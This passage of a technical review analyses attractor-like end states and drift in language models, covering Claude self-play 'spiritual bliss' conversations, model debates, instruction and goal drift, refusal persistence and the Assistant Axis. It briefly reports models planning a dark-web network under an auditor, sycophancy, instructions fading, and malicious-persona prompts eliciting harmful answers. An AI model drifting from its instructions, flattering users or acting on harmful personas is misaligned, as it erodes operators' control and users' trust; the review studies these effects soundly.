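Of 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 were in a third one and only 13 had returned. By these counts, 28 percent of all runs were displaced and had not returned by the end, although the study elsewhere gives 36 percent. If the old cluster were a strong attractor, far more of the 69 should have returned. However, another clustering method found only two large groups in the undisturbed appending loop, so some of these jumps may have been movements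 within a single basin.

Memory has a large effect on how long a disturbance lasts. With the 12,000-character limit, the injected passage drops out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When the loop kept its full history, lasting changes became much more common:

| Injected tokens | Changed cluster at injection | Outside old cluster at the end | Still in the new cluster at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
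| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The second and third columns include only runs that changed cluster at the injection. At high doses, that change is almost automatic because the clusters depend on the last 4,000 characters, and an injection of 1,500 tokens, or about 6,000 characters, fills that whole window. By the end of the run, the window contains only the model's own output, so the later figures are more meaningful. The drop at 2,000 tokens mostly disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps, so it is probably not a real feature of the loop.

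These figures lack the right baseline, which is how often an undisturbed run leaves its cluster between the middle and the end. The 34.7 percent figure can't serve as this baseline because it compares two separate runs. The full-history results show a clear effect of dose, but without the baseline we can't tell how much of the lasting escape is due to sampling.

### Replacing the text or only showing it

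In a loop that replaces its text, an injection can take the place of the model's output. The injected passage then becomes the entire state, and the loop simply starts again from a different text. To separate this effect from the model's response, the study also showed the passage to the model for one step but kept the model's own output as the next state. The rates at which runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partners were:

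| Loop | Injected tokens | Passage replaces the output | Model only sees the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue and append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue and append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase and replace | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarize, negate and replace | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarize, negate and replace | 200 | 92% | 12% |

The study treats the high rates in the replacing loops as an effect of the update rule, not as evidence that the loops are fragile. The rates also indicate that no common end state attracts all texts, since a paraphrase loop restarted from a different text nearly always ends somewhere else.

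The low rates in the last column could mean either that the loop recovered from the disturbance or that the passage hardly changed the model's output in the first place. Comparing the output at the injection step with that of the undisturbed run would distinguish these explanations.

It is unclear how easily off-topic text redirects the dialog loop. After an injection of 5 tokens, 62 percent of runs ended in a different cluster. But the rate did not rise with longer injections. In a later analysis of the assistant's side of the dialog, it was 70 percent for 20 tokens and 58 percent for 400. The switches may therefore largely reflect sampling noise, and the study gives no noise baseline for dialog.

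An 80-token injection redirected 78 percent of dialogs at step 15 but only 52 percent at step 25. The study interprets this as a sign that dialogs become more settled as they proceed. However, an injection at step 25 also leaves the dialog only a few steps to move away.

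## Conversations between two models

Attractor-like states across turns should be easiest to see in self-play, where two instances of one model talk to each other without outside input. Anthropic described the best-known example in the system card for its Claude Opus 4 model, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks.

### Spiritual endings in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and the messages often used Sanskrit words or emoji, or had almost no text. Late in one typical transcript, the messages are "[Silence]"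 and "[Perfect stillness]".

In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji counts varied more between conversations. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but about nine tenths of those uses came from a single conversation that contained 2,725.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without intentional training. Even in automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of conversations reached the state within 50 turns. In one test, where an auditor tried to elicit dangerous behavior, Opus 4 began with plans for a network on the dark web and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with Kyle Fish, who studies model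 welfare at Anthropic, adds that conversations that started out adversarial also reached the state.

An end state that recurs from such different beginnings is a good candidate for an attractor. But Anthropic did not run the perturbation test, which requires disturbing conversations that have already settled, so "attractor-like" is still the accurate term.

The result also depends on whether the instances can end the conversation. When they could, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual phase. Opus 4 therefore produces the bliss state when the software keeps requesting replies long after the model would have stopped.

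### End states in later models

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The prompts were variations of "You may act freely in this open-ended context." The card gives these shares in its text, with a dash where it gives none:

| Model | Most common topic | End state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
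| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performance in the exchange (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about ending (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

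The earlier figure of 90 to 100 percent for Opus 4 counts all conversations that took up consciousness, so comparing it with the 32 percent for Opus 4.1 does not show that the spiritual bliss state became three times rarer. The 2025 card says only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual phase. Later accounts often merge the two measures. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum comment, gives about 100 percent for the spiritual ending, and Ko and Geiping give more than 90 percent for the whole progression.

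The 2026 comparison also uses narrower categories. It counts an ending as bliss if it consists of long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and it counts exchanges of emoji and of blank space separately. In 2025, Anthropic had described emoji and silence as parts of the same spiritual phase. The topic shares are similarly narrow because they count only the dominant topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of the experiment, puts consciousness at about 35 percent for Opus 4, compared with 90 to 100 percent in the earlier card. The 13 percent figure comes from a third setup, in which the model had a task and talked with an auditor.

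The evidence for a change between generations is more reliable because Anthropic used the same method for all the models. But the newer end states may largely result from the models having no way to end the conversation. Much of the circular talk between instances of Mythos Preview is about this constraint. Two instances exchange farewells, the software requests another message, and one of them writes another farewell.

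Emoji endings could be repetition loops like those that occur across tokens, but at the level of whole messages. Once the last several messages are each a single emoji, the context makes another very likely, whatever the conversation was about before. This would explain why models with different favorite topics end their conversations so similarly, but the card reports no test of it.

Anthropic's more recent system cards give less information about self-play. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, nor the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists a section on it. Their chapters on model welfare list interviews, preferences and expressed emotion instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment in the newest card, from November.

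An outside experiment suggests that the state lasted longer than the self-play results indicate. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, compared conversations between two instances with monologues by a single instance. Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behavior in 5 percent of the conversations but in 98 percent of the monologues. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar increase. The monologue rate fell to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 and 3.5 percent for Opus 4.8, although other prompts, such as a menu of possible topics, could still bring out the behavior.

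The 4.5 generation therefore still had the tendency, although its self-play trajectories no longer led to that state. A claim that a model "has" an attractor-like state must specify the whole update rule, including who replies and what instructions the prompt contains.

### Debates within and between model families

Ko and Geiping looked for such states in several model families. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as social policy. One agent supported a statement and the other opposed it, and both received the same kind of background material. Ko and Geiping tested both self-play and mixed play, which used 17 pairings of different models.

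They converted each message into a 384-component sentence embedding. To remove the effect of the topic, they subtracted the average embedding of all messages on that topic. In self-play, the paths of different models began in a shared region and moved apart over the debate.

To measure how separate the end regions are, let W_A be the average squared distance between model A's final messages and their center μ_A. Let D_AB be the average squared distance between a final message of A and one of B. The basin-separation score compares A with the closest other model:

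S(A) = min over B of D_AB / W_A.

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its neighbor's. But the score can never be below 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

D_AB = W_A + W_B + |μ_A − μ_B|²,

and therefore, for the closest model B,

S(A) = 1 + (W_B + |μ_A − μ_B|²) / W_A.

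Two models with identical sets of final messages would each score 2. Four of the eight models scored lower: Claude Opus 4.5 (1.84), GPT-4.1 nano (1.81), Grok 4.1 (1.55) and Nemotron (1.50). Each one's center is closer to the center of another region than it typically is to the model's own final messages.

Low scores don't prove that the regions overlap, either. If a model's variation were spread evenly over 384 dimensions, its standard deviation in any one direction would be only 5 percent of its total spread. Two models whose centers were separated by half that total spread would then be about ten standard deviations apart, and easy to distinguish. A better test would be to train a classifier to identify the model from its final message, try it on new topics, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy for first messages.

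The controls are more convincing. The paths still separated when both agents had the neutral role of discussant, so the debate roles did not create the regions. Ko and Geiping also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and these ended in comparable places. A different embedding model gave similar results.

Sentence embeddings still mix content with style and format, so a region may reflect a habit such as commenting on the discussion rather than a shared conclusion. Ko and Geiping's runs are also short, especially those with Claude Opus 4.5, which lasted only 10 turns. Opus 4's spiritual phase typically came later than that.

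### Which model moves the other

In mixed play, the question is whether a model ends up closer to where its partner would have gone. Let s_A and s_B be the final embeddings of models A and B in self-play on the same topic, and let m_A be A's final embedding when it debates B. The pull on A is

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A pull of 0 means A did not move toward B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. Off-axis drift is the movement perpendicular to the line from s_A to s_B, divided by the distance between them. The dominance of A over B is α_B − α_A. Contraction measures how much closer together the models end than they do in self-play.

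Suppose s_A is at (0, 0) and s_B at (10, 0), and in their debate A ends at (2, 6) and B at (5, 2). The pull on A is 0.2 and the pull on B is 0.5, so A's dominance is 0.3. A's off-axis drift is 0.6. The distance between the two falls from 10 to 5, a contraction of 50 percent.

Averaged over partners, the results included:

| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 |
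| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.734 |

Ko and Geiping conclude that Claude Haiku attracts other models and resists being moved, while GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved. Haiku's dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron and 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 over Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the listed pairings, with GPT-4o mini, so other models may not move it as easily.

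The pull can be positive even without influence, because unrelated points in a high-dimensional space tend to be about equally far apart. If s_A, s_B and m_A are equally far apart, the pull is exactly 0.5 and the off-axis drift is 0.87, close to the values for Gemini Flash and Nemotron. A model's final messages resemble one another, so the pull without influence should be below 0.5, but it will be above 0 whenever messages vary from run to run. One could measure this baseline by replacing m_A with a second self-play run. Dominance needs the same correction, because a model whose final messages vary less will appear to be pulled less.

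Contraction is better evidence of influence, since it should be about zero if the models don't affect each other. It averaged 23.6 percent, ranging from −1.3 percent for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash to 68 percent for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano. Different models therefore usually end closer together than in self-play, but they remain distinct.

The text of the debates also shows the models influencing each other. Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for commentary on the conversation itself, far above the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5, at 0.116. Models paired with Haiku made more such comments than they did in self-play. Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 instead increased flattery in their partners.

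Haiku 4.5 also tended to discuss the conversation itself in Anthropic's experiment, where this was the main subject of half of its conversations. One experiment assigned a debate and the other assigned no task, and different people measured the results in different ways. Finding the same tendency in both is stronger evidence that it is specific to the model than any of the geometric scores.

### Longer runs

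Convergence also occurs in models other than Claude and in conversations longer than 20 turns. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) reports that systems of several interacting models converged in meaning over 200 to 1,000 rounds, though their wording still varied. This happened across model families and without any change to the weights. Thirteen interventions did not reliably restore diversity, including different sampling settings, prompts and combinations of agents, changes to internal vectors, and reinforcement learning.

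The effect persisted over hundreds of rounds, so the behavior in the shorter experiments is less likely to have been only a brief transient, though the states could still be metastable. One model may also have several such states. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell (2026), who found distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict from the input conversation which one would follow.

### Amplification of a small bias

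Ko and Geiping attribute the most common explanation of the bliss state to Scott Alexander, who proposed in 2025 that each instance reflects its partner's positive tendencies in a slightly stronger form, and that these increases compound over the conversation.

A simple model shows what this would require. Let p be the share of a message that consists of thanks or spiritual language, and suppose that each reply multiplies the odds by a constant g:

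p_{t+1} / (1 − p_{t+1}) = g · p_t / (1 − p_t).

This rule has fixed points at p = 0 and p = 1. If g is above 1, any small amount grows until it fills the messages. If g is below 1, it fades. Starting from 1 percent, the share develops as follows:

| g | After 7 messages | After 30 messages | After 50 messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| 1.1 | 1.9% | 15% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 3.5% | 71% | 99% |
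| 1.3 | 6.0% | 96% | 99.98% |

With g = 1.2, the language is barely noticeable at the point where the instances would choose to stop, but dominates by message 30, much as in Opus 4. This value of g was chosen to produce that agreement, so the agreement is not a test. The table shows that a small change in g greatly changes the outcome, so a modest difference in training could remove an end state from one generation to the next.

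The first messages are also a poor predictor of how a conversation will end. If jokes are at first five times as common as thanks, but jokes grow by 10 percent per message and thanks by 20 percent, thanks overtake jokes by the 19th message.

Several findings don't fit the simple version of this explanation. When Ko and Geiping gave both agents neutral roles and asked for their opinions after every turn, each model settled at its own level instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Amplification would have to apply to some traits, such as warmth, and not to others, such as political opinions. Korpman's monologues are a more serious problem. If a partner's reflections drive the process, removing the partner should weaken it, but Opus 4.5 showed the spiritual behavior far more often when it wrote alone. An instance writing alone may still amplify its own earlier text, so the monologues are evidence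 against the partner's role, not against feedback in general.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a simulated user who only ever wrote "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, the model began a story or a similar game and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi". The user's messages never changed, so both the escalation and the final contraction can happen without a partner that amplifies the model's behavior.

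### The trained persona and the missing task

A second explanation is that training gives the model an assistant character that is only loosely defined for situations without a user. Ko and Geiping summarize an account in which the character then settles into whatever manner training reinforced most. This explanation fits the differences between Claude generations and the model-specific habits in debates, and it is related to persona drift, which researchers have measured in conversations with users.

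The differences between generations don't prove this explanation, because successive models can also differ in size and pretraining data. Evans finds that biases from alignment training and conformity don't fully account for the convergence and considers it consistent with how models generate text one token at a time. Perhaps models generally converge in some way when they process their own output, and the persona determines what they converge to.

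The third explanation is that the models have no outside task. Anthropic observed that some pairs invented a small task or question at the start but dropped it within a few turns. The conversations then turned to ending the exchange or fell into repetitive loops. A task supplies new content and a reason to stop. In the simple model above, if a task multiplied the odds by 0.8 after each message, g would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 and the spiritual language would fade.

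The lower rate in task-based tests supports this, but those tests also replaced the second instance with an auditor. Thirteen percent of the conversations in those tests still reached the state, so a task does not always prevent it. The absence of a task can explain why a conversation loses direction, but not why Opus 4 wrote about cosmic unity and Haiku 4.5 wrote about the conversation itself.

These explanations are compatible, but experiments could separate their contributions:

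- To test amplification, give a model single messages with different amounts of thanks or spiritual language and measure the amount in its replies. This gives an estimate of g before any long conversation takes place. If the estimate predicts when conversations reach the bliss state, and which models never do, amplification is a real explanation.
- To test the role of the partner, replace one instance with a fixed series of friendly but neutral messages. If the other instance still reaches the same state, it doesn't need a partner that reflects its tone.
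- To test the persona, give copies of one base model different assistant training and keep everything else the same. The persona account predicts different end states.
- To test the missing task, keep two instances of the same model and vary only whether they have a task, and how often new information arrives.

### Whether theory foresaw any end state

No theory predicted the bliss state. Anthropic called it unexpected, and it was described in dynamical terms only afterwards. The clustering theorems concern vectors across layers and don't predict what two models will talk about. Ko and Geiping cite a proof by Estornell and Liu (2024) that debating models with similar capabilities converge to the majority opinion. This implies that the models will agree, but what they agree on depends on their initial opinions.

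The best predictive result is for a narrower problem, how agents revise their opinions as they exchange messages. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents discussing mathematics questions and political statements. The communities showed three patterns: indifference, polarization and consensus. A model from statistical mechanics, in which agents tend to move toward positions with less social pressure, predicted individual trajectories from the initial opinions alone. The model outperformed standard baselines and also worked for networks of agents that were not used to fit it.

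The fitted model places the communities below a critical "social temperature", which explains why agents that start out indifferent develop firm opinions. The simplest model of this kind, a textbook model of magnets, shows the mechanism. The average opinion m, between −1 and 1, satisfies

m = tanh(m/T).

For a temperature T of 1 or more, the only solution is m = 0. At T = 0.8, m = 0 is unstable, and there are also solutions at about +0.71 and −0.71. The theory predicts that the group will favor one side, but by symmetry it can't predict which. That depends on the starting opinions and on any bias in the agents, such as the stronger pull Zou found from agents with the correct answer, or the frequent drift to the political right on subjective statements.

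Zou's model can predict outcomes because the possible opinions are known in advance and its parameters come from data on similar communities. In an open-ended conversation, the possible outcomes aren't known in advance. Amplification has the same limitation as the magnet model. It can explain why a small bias comes to dominate, but it can't predict which bias will do so unless someone first measures how strongly the language model amplifies each one.

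## Drift in long conversations with users

Unlike self-play, a conversation with a user gets new outside input at every turn. When a model's behavior changes over a long conversation, the cause may be its own earlier replies or simply the user's latest message. Much of the evidence on drift fits either explanation.

Researchers use the word for three kinds of change, which they measure in different ways:

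- A model drifts from its instructions when it stops following a rule from the start of the conversation, such as to answer in French. Researchers ask a test question at each turn and let a program check the answer.
- A model drifts from a goal when its replies no longer serve what the user wanted. Researchers compare its next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model that knows the goal, or check whether it completes the task.
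- A model drifts from its persona when it stops behaving like the assistant character that training gave it. Researchers measure how far its internal vectors move along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters.

These changes can occur separately. A model that follows an instruction to play a pirate has left its assistant persona but hasn't drifted from its instructions.

### Drift as an equilibrium

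*Drift No More?* argues that drift from a goal levels off. It compares the tested model with GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and the user's original goal. If q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to the next token y at turn t, and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's probability, their divergence is

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) ln(q_t(y)/p_t(y)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the tested model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and GPT-4.1 splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51.

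The first section gave the paper's equation for how D changes. If we approximate its systematic part by a straight line, a + bD, the equation becomes

D_{t+1} = D_t + a + bD_t + η_t − δ_t,

where η is noise and δ the effect of a reminder. Without reminders, D stops changing on average when a + bD = 0, so the equilibrium is D* = −a/b. Subtracting D* from both sides gives

D_{t+1} − D* = (1 + b)(D_t − D*) + η_t − δ_t.

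The distance to the equilibrium shrinks if 1 + b lies between −1 and 1, so b acts as a restoring force when it is between −2 and 0. A reminder of strength δ at every turn lowers the equilibrium by δ/|b|.

For example, let a = 3 and b = −0.5, so that D* = 6. Start at D = 2, leave out noise and let each reminder subtract 2 from the next value:

| Turn | No reminder | Reminders after turns 4 and 7 | Reminder after every turn |
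| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 5.94 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 5.97 | 3.72 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 5.43 | 2.00 |

According to the equation, an occasional reminder reduces drift temporarily. This lowers the average drift over the conversation, but only regular reminders lower the equilibrium.

### What the experiments measured

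The paper used two tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules: three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Each turn added a conflicting request, such as including a personal anecdote, and turns 3 and 6 also included reminders of the rules.

The other task was τ-bench, in which a simulated customer deals with a store or an airline. The tested models played the customer, so these results are about drift in simulated users, not assistants. In one case, the customer gave a date of birth that its instructions told it to keep private. Reminders of the goal came at turns 4 and 7, and OpenAI's o1 rated each message from 1 to 5 for how well it fit the goal. The averages over all turns were:

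| Model playing the customer | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Rating without | Rating with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced divergence by 6 to 12 percent and raised the ratings by about half a point or more. Another table in the paper lists much lower divergences and larger reductions, such as from 0.42 to 0.29 for the 8B model. Without reminders, divergence stayed within a narrow range and the ratings were stable or rose slightly, so there was no sign of runaway drift.

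### Whether the equation explains the plateau

To estimate a and b, the paper fitted a straight line to the change in D at each turn as a function of D:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
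| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Negative slopes can arise without a restoring force, although the paper takes them as evidence of one. Suppose D is an independent random number at every turn, with mean μ. The next value is then μ on average, whatever the present one is, so the average change is μ − D. Plotted against D, this is a line with slope −1 and an "equilibrium" at μ. The line explains half of the variance in the changes, and the correlation between D and its change is about −0.7.

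Without reminders, the results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B match this case almost exactly, with slopes close to −1 and 49 percent of the variance explained. A force that pulled D back gradually would give a slope clearly between −1 and 0. For Llama 8B with reminders, 1 + b is −1.44, so by the paper's equation any deviation would change sign and grow by 44 percent each turn. This is probably due to the small sample, because each fit appears to use only the seven changes between eight turns. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 70B rose with reminders instead of falling.

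The paper fitted the equation but did not use it to predict turns or conversations left out of the fit. One could estimate b from conversations without reminders and then predict how quickly the effect of a single reminder fades. If the noise were memoryless, the effect would be gone by the next turn.

A plateau can have causes other than a restoring force. A small model differs from GPT-4.1 in style from the first turn, and this difference may account for most of D. GPT-4.1 also receives the same conversation, including every departure from the goal. If both models adapt to it in the same way, D can stay level while both move away from what the user wanted. The stable ratings are evidence against such shared drift, although o1 had GPT-4.1's reply as a reference when it produced them.

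### Instructions that fade

An earlier experiment did find a steady decline. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, which is a set of instructions at the start of the context for how the model should behave. One of the prompts was to always reply in French.

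At every round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the probability that it was in French. The scores, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, fell significantly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5's score fell by about 10 percent. These are old models, and eight rounds are too few to show whether the scores would have leveled off.

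Li and colleagues suspect that the model's attention to the system prompt declines as the conversation goes on. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they tracked the share of one head's attention that went to the prompt. This share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. The tendency of attention to spread more evenly in long contexts can't fully explain this pattern, because it would reduce the prompt's share with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

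One explanation of the pattern uses a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks or normalization. If the prompt's token vectors lie in a narrow cone of directions, everything the model writes stays close to that cone, while the other speaker's text can introduce new directions. But this result assumes that each attention head maps vectors in the cone back into it, which is already most of the conclusion.

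Li and colleagues tested the idea by raising the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reducing the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 10 percent becomes 32 percent. Models then followed their prompts better but lost some accuracy on a general knowledge test. Repeating the prompt before user messages also helped, especially in later rounds. Both results show that a more prominent prompt has more influence, but they don't show that lost attention caused the fading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that the two occur together.

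The other speaker's text may itself cause drift. Over the rounds, the tested copy increasingly followed its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. The partner's messages were examples of the prompted behavior, and the model may have imitated them.

### Early mistakes that persist

Some changes remain even after the user repeats everything the model needs to know. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete task descriptions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. A math problem might begin with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the numbers would follow in later messages. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries.

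Performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the model got the whole description at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the description accounted for little of the loss. Most of the loss was in reliability. In scores from ten runs of each task description, the 90th percentile fell by 16 percent, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. A gap of about 30 points remained even when the sampling temperature was zero for both the model and the simulated user.

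Laban and colleagues found that models often guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too much. Two further setups tested whether repetition helps, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model gets the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
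| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last row comes close to testing whether models can recover. Its final message contains the same information as the single message in the first row, so the main difference is the conversation before it. Restating the information recovered only about half of the lost performance, and the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowers performance.

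The problem is an early mistake that stays in the context rather than a gradual drift, and Laban and colleagues saw it even in two-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands, not to a loss of ability, and reports that a method aimed at this gap reduces the problem considerably. Laban and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, so current ones may recover better.

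### How long one answer influences the next

If the conversation history keeps a model behaving as it did before, a model that has just refused a request should be more likely to refuse the next one. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for refusals, factual errors (hallucinations) and sycophancy, which here means giving in to the user's stated opinion. They ran 20-turn conversations with three open models and treated each behavior as a Markov chain with two states, present and absent.

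On one set of mostly harmful requests, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal, but only 33 percent of the time after an answer. The difference, 0.57, is the chain's second eigenvalue λ₂. The influence of the starting state after k turns is λ₂^k, which is 0.19 after three turns and 0.06 after five. Averaged over all behaviors and models, λ₂ was 0.31, so the influence falls to 0.03 after three turns.

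A system whose state loses its influence this quickly isn't trapped, although Simhi and colleagues call the effect a "geometric trap". They also found that answers two and three turns back had a small influence, so the model has somewhat more memory than the chain does.

Part of the apparent influence of earlier answers also comes from the order of the questions. The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar requests without the first refusal influencing the second. When they shuffled the questions, the average λ₂ fell from 0.31 to 0.06. They conclude that history matters only when the topic stays the same, but the model's tendency to answer similar questions similarly would explain the drop equally well.

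A better test holds the question fixed and varies only the preceding behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method gave values between 0.03 and 0.20, with the highest for one of the sycophancy tests. It covered only questions that the model had answered both ways, so these values aren't directly comparable with the others. They suggest that the preceding behavior has a real but modest effect.

The "trap" refers to the model's internal vectors. For each behavior, the researchers measured the angle between the average vector when the behavior was present and the average vector when it was absent. Larger angles went with larger λ₂, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets. But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence while leaving the angles almost unchanged, so a large angle is not enough to hold a model in its earlier behavior. Simhi and colleagues say that their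 correlation doesn't establish a cause.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift has the most direct internal measure, a direction in the residual stream called the Assistant Axis. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the answers, and they did the same for the model's ordinary assistant behavior. The axis is the assistant average minus the average over all roles.

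The direction that separates the assistant from other roles is close to the one in which the role vectors vary most, so this contrast is a major feature of how these models represent characters. Pushing the vectors away from the assistant end made the models more readily claim to be someone else. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose, similar to what Claude Opus 4 wrote in conversations with itself.

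Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other language models play users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed in the assistant range when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

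The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the model's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change in position since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

The low figure for the change fits that conclusion, because the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. If successive positions have a correlation of 0.8, the latest message can explain at most 10 percent of the change, even if it determines the position completely. Predicting the position from the latest message and the previous position together would show how much the history adds, as would sending a late message in a fresh conversation. Without such a test, we can't rule out that much of the drift in therapy-like conversations just reflects users writing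 more and more emotionally.

Another limitation, shared with the work of Laban and colleagues, is that the users are simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares human and simulated users on relationship-seeking, or attempts to form a personal bond. In conversations with humans, more relationship-seeking by either the user or the model led to more by the other. Simulated users kept it at a high level whatever the model did, and the model gradually disengaged. Simulations may therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs with real people.

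### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether they could prevent the drift. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, v is the axis with length 1 and τ is a threshold, their method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, the method raises a component of 3 along the axis to 5 and leaves a component of 8 unchanged. It is called activation capping, although it sets a minimum. Unlike a restoring force, it has no effect until the component falls below the threshold.

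They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. When prompts assigned the model a malicious persona, harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent, and overall performance on four tests of ability did not drop. The researchers chose the best of many settings, so the trade-off may be slightly worse on new data.

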